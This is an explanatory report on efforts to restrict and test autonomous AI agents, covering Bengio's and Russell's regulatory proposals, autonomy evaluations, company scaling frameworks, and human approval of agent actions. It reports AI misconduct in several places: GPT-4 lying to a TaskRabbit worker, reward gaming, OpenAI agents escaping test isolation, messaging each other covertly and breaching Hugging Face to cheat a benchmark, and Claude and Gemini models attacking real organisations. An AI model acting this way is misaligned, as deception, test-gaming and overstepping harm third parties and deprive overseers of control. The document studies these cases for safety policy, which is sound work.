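Bengio admitted that a safe design would not stop others from building dangerous systems, especially to gain an advantage in war or business. He cited nuclear power and human cloning as areas where countries had reached agreements, but doubted that they could achieve the coordination a ban would need under current international politics.

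### Bengio's requests to the Senate

In his July Senate testimony, Bengio named four factors that governments could influence: who has access to an AI system, whether its goals match people's, how capable it is, and its "scope of actions", or how much it can affect the world. An AI system that controls powerful weapons can do far more damage than an equally intelligent one that controls a building's heating. Turning a chatbot into an agent changes its scope of actions more than it changes the other three factors.

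Bengio asked governments to limit the ability of highly capable systems to act in the world through the internet or specialised tools. His testimony linked to OpenAI's plugin documentation. He also wanted licences for companies and people with access to such systems, a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and criminal penalties to back restrictions on dangerous systems. He compared limits on access to the rules for airline pilots. Very few people may fly a passenger jet, and choosing them for skill and integrity makes accidents much rarer.

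Bengio wanted strict requirements or bans on developing "highly advanced" AI with methods that might give it goals of its own, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), until there was clear evidence of safety. Such a ban would have been hard to word. OpenAI had already used a form of reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT more polite and accurate, so naming the method would have done little to help a regulator identify which systems to restrict. The regulator would also have had to decide where "highly advanced" began.

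Bengio told the senators that the right regulation could make a rogue AI less likely by "maybe a factor of 100", according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He mentioned calculations but did not present them, and there is no record of past rogue AIs to check them against, so the figure mostly reflects his confidence in regulation. He added that regulation would not eliminate the risk, because some people would ignore the rules.

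### Open-ended goals

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety proposed restricting what people could ask an agent to do. They thought AI systems should refuse to act on their own in the real world to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, until research had shown that people could control these systems.

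Their main reason was proxy gaming. People often cannot measure what they want, so they give a system a measurable substitute, and the system finds a way to score well on it without doing what they wanted. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also awards points for hitting targets. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over. It crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race, but still scored more than it would have by following the course.

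An open-ended goal makes this worse because it is never fully met. An agent that has to book a direct flight for under €200 can stop when it finds one, but an agent that has to make as much money as possible can always make more, so it has a reason to try every loophole. Hendrycks and colleagues expected more intelligent agents to find more loopholes, and agents with more permissions to do more damage with them.

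They also worried about goal drift, in which an agent's goals change over time. People who first want money for what it buys sometimes come to want it for its own sake, and agents trained by reward might change in a similar way. The researchers called this part of their paper the most speculative. The concern also depends on agents continuing to learn after training, and the model inside Auto-GPT did not.

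Unlike a ban on executives, a rule about goals distinguishes ChaosGPT, whose user told it to establish global dominance, from an assistant that asks a shop for a refund. Developers can also train models to refuse goals like ChaosGPT's without waiting for lawmakers to define an agent. But plenty of ordinary work, such as running an online shop, is open-ended too. A user can also break an open-ended goal into small tasks that each look harmless. BabyAGI did this automatically, so a model that judged each task separately might not have refused any of them.

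### Russell's licences and recalls

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified beside Bengio. He wanted governments to license the companies that provide AI systems, and to register hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He argued in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that this need not be a great burden, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open and about 50,000 new restaurants still open every year.

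His more original proposal was a list of things that no AI system may do. If a system copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or helped someone make biological weapons, its provider would have to withdraw it from the market immediately and might also pay a fine. He also proposed a legal duty to be able to shut down a system and all its copies.

Russell called these rules "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. He mainly wanted to change what companies spend money on. He estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups working on human-level AI, and no government agency could match that. A company that had to withdraw its product until it could show that the behaviour would never recur might go out of business. That risk would give it a strong reason to understand or redesign its systems.

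Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the third witness, agreed that governments needed a way to recall systems, because dangerous ones would sometimes pass tests. Senator Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, remembered that many consumers ignored product recalls. This would be a serious problem for a model that people have downloaded, but less so for one that runs on its developer's computers, since the developer can switch it off for everyone. A recall would also be too late to stop an agent that had already copied itself to computers nobody had found.

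Russell also supported a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. He meant civilian uses, such as a door camera with a gun attached, as well as military ones. The simplest version would forbid computers to control any device designed to cause physical harm. He thought a general ban on autonomous weapons would be politically difficult, but saw a chance of agreement on nuclear weapons, because the United States and China had both said that AI should not decide to launch them. A ban on one action restricts only that action, but it is much easier to write than a ban on a kind of system, because it applies however intelligent the system is.

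### The pause letter and "Managing AI Risks"

The best-known demand of 2023 was for AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, made it in an open letter published on 22 March, the day before OpenAI announced plugins. The letter also called for new regulators, audits and liability for harm, but did not mention agents or tool use. A pause would not have stopped Auto-GPT, which ran on GPT-4, though it would have delayed the models that later made agents reliable.

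Bengio signed the letter with agents in mind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #6* quotes his concern that someone might develop "dangerous autonomous AI systems" in the foreseeable future. At the July hearing Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush with very few law enforcers. He said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and no six-month pause took place.

In October, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 21 other researchers made a broader case in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). They asked governments to prepare special measures for exceptionally capable systems, such as autonomous ones that could escape human control. They said governments should be ready to license the development of these systems, "restrict their autonomy in key societal roles", and halt development or use if worrying capabilities appeared. Governments should also be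 ready to control access and require security that could keep out another country's hackers. The measures would stay in place until adequate protections existed.

The researchers' proposal was more cautious than Bengio's post in May. They wanted governments to build the power to ban or restrict such systems, and to use it if the systems appeared. They also explained why agents might gain power without scheming for it. As agents become faster and cheaper than workers, a company that pays people to check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Companies, armies and governments could each reduce their checks for sensible reasons and together give agents control of important parts of society.

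A revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in *Science* in May 2024 and said that existing plans "barely address autonomous systems". It proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. That lets people who disagree about the speed of AI progress support the same law, because those who expect slow progress would expect the strict rules never to apply.

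### Where to draw the line

Bengio's distinction between AI scientists and AI executives is hard to maintain. If a scientist can answer "What should I do next to achieve this goal?", a program like Auto-GPT can make it act as an executive by asking repeatedly and carrying out the answers.

Bengio's revised post, *AI Scientists*, largely concedes the point. It reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a network that only generates theories. A separate network answers questions, and Bengio calls it the "AI Agent" because people can use its answers to plan and act. The safest system is therefore less useful than the one he described in May. It would produce something like a stream of physics papers but could not answer a direct question about them.

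A government that wanted to ban autonomous agents could prohibit the programs themselves, but anyone with some programming experience can write one. It could keep the most capable models from the public, but people would then lose the chatbots that use them too. The most practical option is probably to require companies that run models to control how customers use them. Amodei told the senators that a developer that runs its own model can monitor use, change the model and cut off a customer. Auto-GPT's users needed paid access to GPT-4, so OpenAI could have tried to block them, although an agent's requests can look much like those of any other software.

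Supporters can reply that a ban was meant only for powerful systems. Bengio and colleagues wanted the closest scrutiny for the few models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers and as little bureaucracy as possible for small, predictable ones, so hobbyists with weak agents could carry on. This is a good answer for 2023, when even the best agents were weak. But hobbyists were using GPT-4, one of the most advanced models of its day, within weeks of its release, so a government would have had to judge how dangerous it could become inside other people's software.

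A ban on acting also leaves people free to act on what an AI system tells them. The Center for AI Safety thought AI tools were probably safer than agents, but warned that people could still use them to make propaganda or weapons, or trust them too much. The *Annotated reply* goes further, suggesting that agents under the right incentives and constraints might be safer on balance, because a tool does whatever a person with bad ethics wants. That seems too hopeful about agents, since the same person could give one a harmful goal. But it is a fair objection to Bengio's claim that AI scientists make it unnecessary to solve the alignment problem, because a system with no goals of its own can still be used to pursue the user's.

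### What would count as proof

In 2023 no company, however careful, knew how to meet the condition "unless proven safe". Russell told the Senate that nobody yet knew how to write "a useful safety criterion" that would rule out the systems that threaten humanity's existence and no others. A government could have written a rule that covered every dangerous system, but it would also have covered many harmless ones.

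Russell did not think this excused developers. Makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants have to show that their products meet safety criteria before they sell them, and he wanted the same for AI. If a provider can't do it, he wrote, "so be it". Taken literally, this turns a licensing system into a ban until the science exists to show that AI systems are safe. By December he had narrowed the demand. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), he called "safe" too general and ill-defined a requirement for now. He wanted developers to prove instead that their systems will not cross specific red lines, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers.

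That request is clearer but still very hard to meet. A test can show that an agent did not break into a computer on a thousand occasions, but Russell wanted a guarantee covering every other occasion as well. He compared this with nuclear power, saying that regulators had once required plant designs to allow no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years and now required no more than one in 10 million. Engineers can calculate such figures because they understand the materials and the design. Russell said that a similar understanding of AI was in its infancy.

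Bengio and colleagues proposed a compromise in Science. Developers would submit a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the hazards, describes the precautions and gives evidence that the system will not cross certain red lines. Regulators would set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts and outside auditors to check the argument. The researchers noted that a safety case is easier to make for a system with limited abilities, so companies with weak systems would have little to fear. This approach looks more workable than requiring a mathematical proof, but an official must still decide how much evidence is enough, and the developer will usually know more than that official.

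Bengio's revised post proposes that, before an agent takes an action, a separate system estimate the probability that it leads to major harm, and block it if that probability exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by people. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 99%, implies that an action is harmless, and another, with a probability of 1%, implies that it is disastrous. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would allow the action. Bengio's system would average the two predictions, weighted by the theories' probabilities, get a 1% chance of disaster, and block the action.

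The method addresses a weakness of testing by checking each action in its actual context. But Bengio's guarantee covers one action at a time, and an agent takes many. If every action carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, an agent that took a million actions would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. The risk threshold would have to fall as agents did more. The risk estimates also have to be accurate. Bengio's argument that they would be depends on how networks behave as they become larger and train for longer, but training time is always limited.

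### Released models and international rivals

When a company releases a model for anyone to download, it gives up the controls Amodei described. Bengio told the senators that he had supported open-source software throughout his career, but thought governments should stop further releases of large models. Very few companies could afford to train such a model, but adapting a released one cost very little. In a follow-up post, discussed on the forum LessWrong under the title *Yoshua Bengio: How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he conceded that knowing how to build safe AI would not stop others from building rogue AI. Amodei thought the models released so far posed limited risks, but that the trend was very dangerous.

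In his December statement, Russell proposes requiring every copy of an open model to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. He also says in the statement that people can very easily remove the safeguards from open models. Anyone who wanted to misuse a copy would presumably remove the shutdown code as well.

Russell's more ambitious answer was to build computers that run a program only if they can confirm that it is safe, whereas ordinary computers run any program unless something identifies it as harmful. At first, the hardware could check for a digital signature from an authorised software producer, much as many web browsers do. Eventually each program would carry a mathematical proof of safety, which the hardware could check quickly. He thought this could work because only a few companies make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars,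 so criminals could not easily make their own.

Russell admitted the change would be a huge undertaking. The signature system seems technically possible, but whoever issued the signatures would gain a lot of power over what everyone else could run. Proofs would avoid that, and programmers have known how to attach them to simpler software since the 1990s. But somebody would first have to write a proof for a language model, which brings back the problem Russell had described to the Senate.

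Rival countries pose a similar difficulty. A commenter on the *Annotated reply* argued that the United States could best protect itself against a state such as North Korea by having better AI. In response to this kind of worry, Russell, who had visited China a month before the hearing, said that Americans slightly overstated the threat from its AI companies, which he thought mostly copied American systems. That judgement now looks wrong. He also argued that every country has an interest in keeping AI under human control, and compared this to the shared interest that led countries to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Bengio wanted a treaty and a UN agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, and thought that agreement with China had to come first.

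Human cloning is a weak precedent for such a treaty because few people stood to profit from it, whereas Russell himself put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Nuclear arms control is a better comparison. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted that countries have accepted intrusive inspections, and that on the public record the strongest inspection systems have never missed a major violation. Inspectors who now look for uranium and missiles could perhaps count AI chips and data centres, and so help to enforce limits on training powerful models, but they could not search the world's computers for agent programs.

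Competition is also one of the best arguments for a binding rule. If companies that keep people in charge lose out to companies that don't, they will break voluntary promises once keeping them costs money. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted standards that applied to everyone. Competition is a reason to want a ban, but it does not make one easier to agree on.

### What became of the ban

Bengio had feared commercial pressure, and in early 2025 he called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible" and said that companies were putting their resources into agents because that was where they could "make the fast buck", according to Fortune (2026). His own proposal has since changed. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he suggested using "Scientist AI", a system without goals, to monitor other companies' agents and block dangerous actions. He now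 leads LawZero, a nonprofit that develops the idea.

More recently Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had found a way to turn Scientist AI into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. This answers the most common practical objection, that customers want agents, but it is far from a ban on autonomous systems. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the guarantees would hold in practice, and think leading models are improving so quickly that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio still wants regulation, and told Fortune that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands. LawZero has recruited a prominent board partly for that reason.

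In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face also argued for a ban. They ranked agents by how much control users give up, and argued that the risks to people grow with each level. They wanted developers to stop short of the highest level, where a system writes and runs its own code without human constraints. Their scale is more practical than a single line between tools and agents. But benefits can also grow with autonomy, so rising risk is not enough to justify a ban at any particular level. Auto-GPT could already write and run code in 2023, and programmers now use such agents every day. Whether those agents count as fully autonomous depends on the limits people place on them.

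Licensing proposals got no further than the Hawley-Blumenthal framework of September 2023, which Congress never enacted. Russell's proposal for recalls has had more success, since the European Union's AI Office can now make a developer restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. However, the office has to judge the risk and has no fixed list of forbidden behaviour. The escapes from test environments that Soares reported look close to what Russell wanted to forbid, but Russell's penalty, like the EU's powers, is hard to apply to unreleased models.

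In 2023 Amodei asked the Senate for compulsory tests, and said that Auto-GPT was not very effective but might be "a taste of the future". In his 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Like the pause letter's proposal, this slowdown would apply to models, so people could still build agents with existing ones.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact would be much weaker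 than Bengio's May 2023 proposal, since countries could sign it and still allow every agent now on sale. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British law on AI.

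## Testing an agent before it is released

Executive Order 14110, the G7 code and most of the companies' own promises relied on testing AI systems, which anyone with access could do, because nobody in 2023 could prove that a system was safe. People hoped tests would show whether an agent was reliable enough for its job, such as handling refunds for a shop. Safety researchers also wanted to know whether the model inside an agent was capable enough to be dangerous on its own, for example by copying itself to other computers and earning the money to rent them. They call tests of that ability autonomy evaluations.

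Testers need a long record of successes to show that an agent is reliable, but only one success to show that a model has a dangerous ability. A long record of failures does not rule out that ability, because the testers may have set the agent up badly.

### Whether an agent is reliable enough

In OpenAI's white paper, Shavit and colleagues gave the job of checking reliability to the deployer or the user. They warned that even rare errors compound over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through n steps without an error is:

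P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would have to cut its errors from one step in 100 to roughly one in 500.

Checking such a low error rate takes many trials. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in N independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/N. Showing that an agent fails at most 0.2% of the time therefore takes about 1,500 trials without a failure, and that covers only one kind of step. A shop could easily test an agent on 1,500 order lookups, but not on 1,500 disputes with real customers.

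The formula underestimates how often agents succeed if they can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs four out of five mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.8% right the first time. Programming suits agents partly because code that doesn't run reveals the mistake at once. An agent that wrongly accepts a €40 settlement may get no such signal, and may be unable to undo the mistake even if it does.

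Real errors are not independent either. If an agent misunderstands the goal at the start, it can carry out the other 49 steps correctly and still produce something useless. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult tasks. In that case, the agent will finish more tasks than the formula predicts but fail the difficult ones nearly every time. The formula also treats a badly named file and a payment to the wrong person as equally serious.

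Deployers can make testing manageable by dividing the agent's job into parts. Shavit and colleagues described an early deployer that was building an agent to fix problems on Amazon's cloud service. The deployer split the work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and wrote separate tests for each. Deployers who can't list every subtask could start with the riskiest actions, such as payments.

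An agent may do well on each part of a task in testing and still fail to put the parts together. A refund assistant might read the shop's policy correctly, calculate the refund correctly and write a clear email, but copy the amount from a different order into it. Agents also meet situations nobody thought to test, a problem that has slowed the introduction of self-driving cars. Shavit and colleagues saw few better solutions than testing the whole agent in simulated or real conditions as close as possible to actual use. They left open how much testing would be "sufficient", and thought deployers and users might have to rely more on other precautions, such as human approval, until tests improved.

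### ARC's test of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and access to a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC built this basic agent program before Auto-GPT existed.

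The versions of GPT-4 that ARC tested were ineffective at this task. In one episode that became famous, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

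People who retell the story often leave out how much the researchers helped. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which draws on METR's fuller account, reports that the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a worker. The episode is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could get around an obstacle on its own, but better evidence that it could deceive a person when telling the truth would hinder its task.

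ARC tested early versions of GPT-4, not the one OpenAI released. The final version could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), published that October, nevertheless reported ARC's conclusion that the model was unlikely to be able to replicate itself. That was probably true of the final version too, given how often Auto-GPT got stuck in loops, but ARC's preliminary experiments could not establish it.

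### METR's 12 tasks

By the end of 2023, METR had a more systematic test, in which Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents 12 tasks. One was to write a new language-model agent, and another was to write a script that would start an agent automatically whenever its computer restarted. The agents failed the harder tasks but made some progress on them.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that METR tested the abilities needed for self-replication separately instead of asking an agent to go through the whole process. This is safer, and partial results can give early warning as agents improve. But an agent that passed all 12 of METR's tasks might still be unable to combine them.

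Kinniment and colleagues were more worried about what their test might miss. They expected that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, could turn existing models into much more competent agents, even without targeting replication. They also warned that once a system can copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, it may become much harder to limit what it can do. A test that detects this ability only after it has fully developed could come too late.

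*GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that OpenAI's next major model scored 0% on autonomous replication tasks in 100 trials, although it completed some of the substeps. By the same rule of thumb, no successes in 100 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. That rate would make a refund assistant useless, but an agent trying to copy itself may be able to try again, and 100 independent attempts at 3% each would give it about a 95% chance of at least one success.

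### From tests to commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models for several dangers, including the ability to self-replicate and the effects of tool use. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, so they did not apply to GPT-4 or the agents people were building with it. They also did not say what a company had to do if a model failed, so a company could find that its model could copy itself, publish the result and still release the model.

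In its October update, OpenAI said it had helped start a working group in which AI developers would confidentially tell one another about dangerous capabilities such as self-replication. It also described a joint safety board with Microsoft that approved decisions by either company to release models above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. Requiring a second company's approval was a stronger check than relying on OpenAI's alone, but Microsoft also stood to profit from the release.

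Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, attached consequences to test results. It adapted METR's idea and put more weight on offensive abilities. As quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the policy would have Anthropic test whether a model could make "meaningful progress" towards accumulating resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving without human help. A model that showed even low-level autonomous abilities would need stricter security and release conditions. If these were not ready, Anthropic would have to delay the release or pause the training of more capable models. Anthropic itself would run the tests and judge the results.

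On 18 December OpenAI (2023) published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which set out four levels of risk for autonomy. OpenAI would assess each model before and after adding safeguards, and the level after safeguards would determine what it could do with the model.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do if the model is still at this level after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions on explicit instruction | Release it |
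| Medium | Reliably chain actions together and acquire resources, or complete well-specified coding tasks in a small project | Release it |
| High | Carry out new, open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself | Keep developing it, but not release it |
| Critical | Survive at a profit and copy itself with minimal instruction, or steal itself past current security, or do AI research without people | Only work that makes it safer |

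A model that reached the high level before safeguards would also need tighter security against theft. OpenAI's examples of the medium level were renting a cloud server and completing a job on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. The framework therefore allowed OpenAI to sell an agent that earned money and rented its own computers, which was far beyond anything Auto-GPT could do. Because the framework was about catastrophes, a company would have learned little from its scores about whether an agent would spend a customer's money sensibly.

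OpenAI's staff would run the tests and report each month to a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership. The group would make recommendations, but the leadership would decide and could act without the group's participation. The board of directors could overrule the leadership, but no government would have a part in the decision.

### Weaknesses of the tests

Testers can only try an agent in situations they have thought of. OpenAI conceded in October 2023 that there were "limits to what anyone can learn in a lab" and promised to keep looking for misuse after release.

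The companies also had an interest in the results. OpenAI wrote its own thresholds, which it called "speculative", and then judged whether its models had crossed them. A company that wanted a reassuring result could put little effort into drawing out its model's best performance. OpenAI tried to guard against this by promising to test the "worst known case", using carefully written prompts and versions of the model with extra training and no safeguards. It would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It also promised outside audits, but the Safety Advisory Group would decide how often to hold them, unless the leadership or the board asked for one.

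One practical reason to let companies set the thresholds in 2023 was that few people elsewhere had the necessary access and expertise. Fiona Phillips, who leads the AI practice at the law firm Marks & Clerk, argued in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that government bodies still lack the technical knowledge to hold developers to account.

Agent programs can also improve after a model's release. Auto-GPT appeared 16 days after GPT-4, and later programs got better results from the same model. A developer can test a new model only with the agent programs that exist at the time. OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any significant change in capability, but it would first have to notice the new agent programs that other people had built.

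### How companies treat autonomy now

Later versions of the frameworks put less emphasis on self-copying and more on AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with one for automating AI research, and kept general autonomy as a checkpoint that calls for further study. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its formally tracked risks to a list of research topics, but kept a threshold for AI systems that can improve themselves. The change makes some sense, because a model that can do AI research could speed up progress towards every other dangerous ability. However, neither company still has a separate threshold for whether a model can survive on its own, which was the original question in 2023.

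Agents have since become far more capable. By METR's measure, the best now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and they can work for a long time without help. In 2026, during a safety test in which nobody intended it to reach the real internet, a version of Anthropic's Claude needed an account on a real website and tried to get money for a phone number. It failed, then found an email provider that didn't require one and opened the account itself, whereas in 2023 ARC's researchers had to give GPT-4 its account.

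### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found ways to leave one another messages, shared discoveries and divided up the work.

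The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their task, but they had concluded from the test's public documentation that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents' continued attack on another company could not have raised their scores.

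OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. They first exchanged messages during training in May, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were. They had the affected system repaired, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI led the company to the cause. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

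The immediate damage was limited, and OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. The company isolated the research model and tightened its controls. It also paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out an independent investigation.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding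 between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the exercises.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, Claude published harmful software in a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

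Anthropic at first considered these incidents mainly operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it largely withdrew that explanation and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Researchers had taken the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published the harmful software, restarted it from various points, and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

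Google's incidents happened in May, also in exercises run by Irregular. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems while attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google said it had contacted those affected and that its testing partner had changed its procedures. Irregular said it told the AI companies involved in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm the incidents until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Meta has disclosed a similar case, according to the International Bar Association.

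Britain's AI Security Institute, a government tester, also had trouble when it gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Correcting Irregular's mistake would not have prevented this, because the institute had provided the internet access deliberately.

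In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further, less serious cases, in which models submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

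### Supervising the tests

The autonomy thresholds of 2023 would have been a poor guide to these incidents, because they measured what a model could do, while the incidents also depended on what it would do to finish a task. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued goals beyond its exercises or tried to escape oversight. OpenAI's 2023 framework made this distinction for models at the critical level, requiring dependable evidence that such a model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless told to, but a model far below that level can still break into a company's systems while trying to pass a test.

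Developers often test models without the safeguards they add for customers, to find out what the underlying model can do. This is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it means that isolating the test is one of the few protections for everyone else. Anthropic now thinks test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had improved its containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside evaluators by the end of August.

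Shavit and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem in the white paper. They doubted that existing methods of isolation could contain highly capable agents, and asked how anyone could test those methods without risking an escape. But they also recommended testing agents in conditions as close as possible to real use, and isolation makes that harder. Testing an agent without internet access can't show how it would behave on the real internet, and a convincing imitation is expensive to build and may still contain clues that it is fake.

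Anthropic has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, to see whether a model will give up or attack something outside the exercise. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always correctly wrote beforehand that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

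## Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions

When tests cannot show that an agent is reliable, its deployer can require a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. People often call this keeping a human in the loop. It was the most common demand of 2023, and it appeals because the user decides whether to act, as she would with a chatbot, while the agent still does the work.

Requiring approval only partly restores the safeguard that exists with a chatbot. A chatbot's user has to act on the answer herself, whereas an agent's user only has to agree, and agreeing is the quickest way to finish the job. Researchers knew long before 2023 that people in this position tend to stop checking, and there is now data on how often this happens with agents.

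### How an approval works

An approval interrupts the agent program at the point where the model's text would become an action:

1. The model proposes an action, such as running a search or sending an email.
2. The program checks whether this kind of action needs approval and, if it does, pauses.
3. The program shows a person some account of the action.
4. The person allows the action, refuses it or changes it.
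5. The program carries out what the person allowed, or tells the model about the refusal so that it can propose something else.

By default, Auto-GPT required the user's approval before every action. A user who wanted a recipe for vegan chocolate would first have had to approve a web search for popular recipes. Continuous mode removed this requirement. AgentGPT's founders promised confirmations too, but these would have gone to people who could not code and would have found technical commands harder to judge.

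Requiring approval for every action makes an agent much less useful. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask by default before every file change and operating system command. Anthropic conceded in a March 2026 product announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

If an agent asks for approval of only some actions, it needs a rule that picks the right ones. Suppose the refund assistant has to ask before it spends money. Accepting the shop's €40 offer spends nothing, so the assistant would accept without asking, and the customer would still be €50 short. If it had to ask before sending any email, she could catch the mistake, but she would also have to approve every polite reply.

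How the assistant describes the action in step 3 matters just as much. It could ask "Send this reply to the shop?" or "Accept €40 and give up the other €50?" Both questions describe the same action accurately, but only the second shows the customer what she stands to lose. To write the second, the assistant has to work out the action's consequences, probably using the same model that rated the offer acceptable.

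### What OpenAI's white paper asked for

Shavit and colleagues wanted users to approve decisions where even a small chance of a mistake was unacceptable, such as a large payment that nobody could reverse. For actions that are easier to undo, they thought it might be enough to keep a log for the user to read afterwards, which would barely slow the agent down. They left open whether some actions, such as forming a legal contract, should always need approval, and how much this should depend on the model's past performance at the task.

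One simple way to choose is to compare the loss that an approval prevents with the cost of asking. Suppose the agent gets an action wrong with probability p, the mistake costs L, the person catches it with probability q, and asking takes up time worth c. Asking is then worthwhile when:

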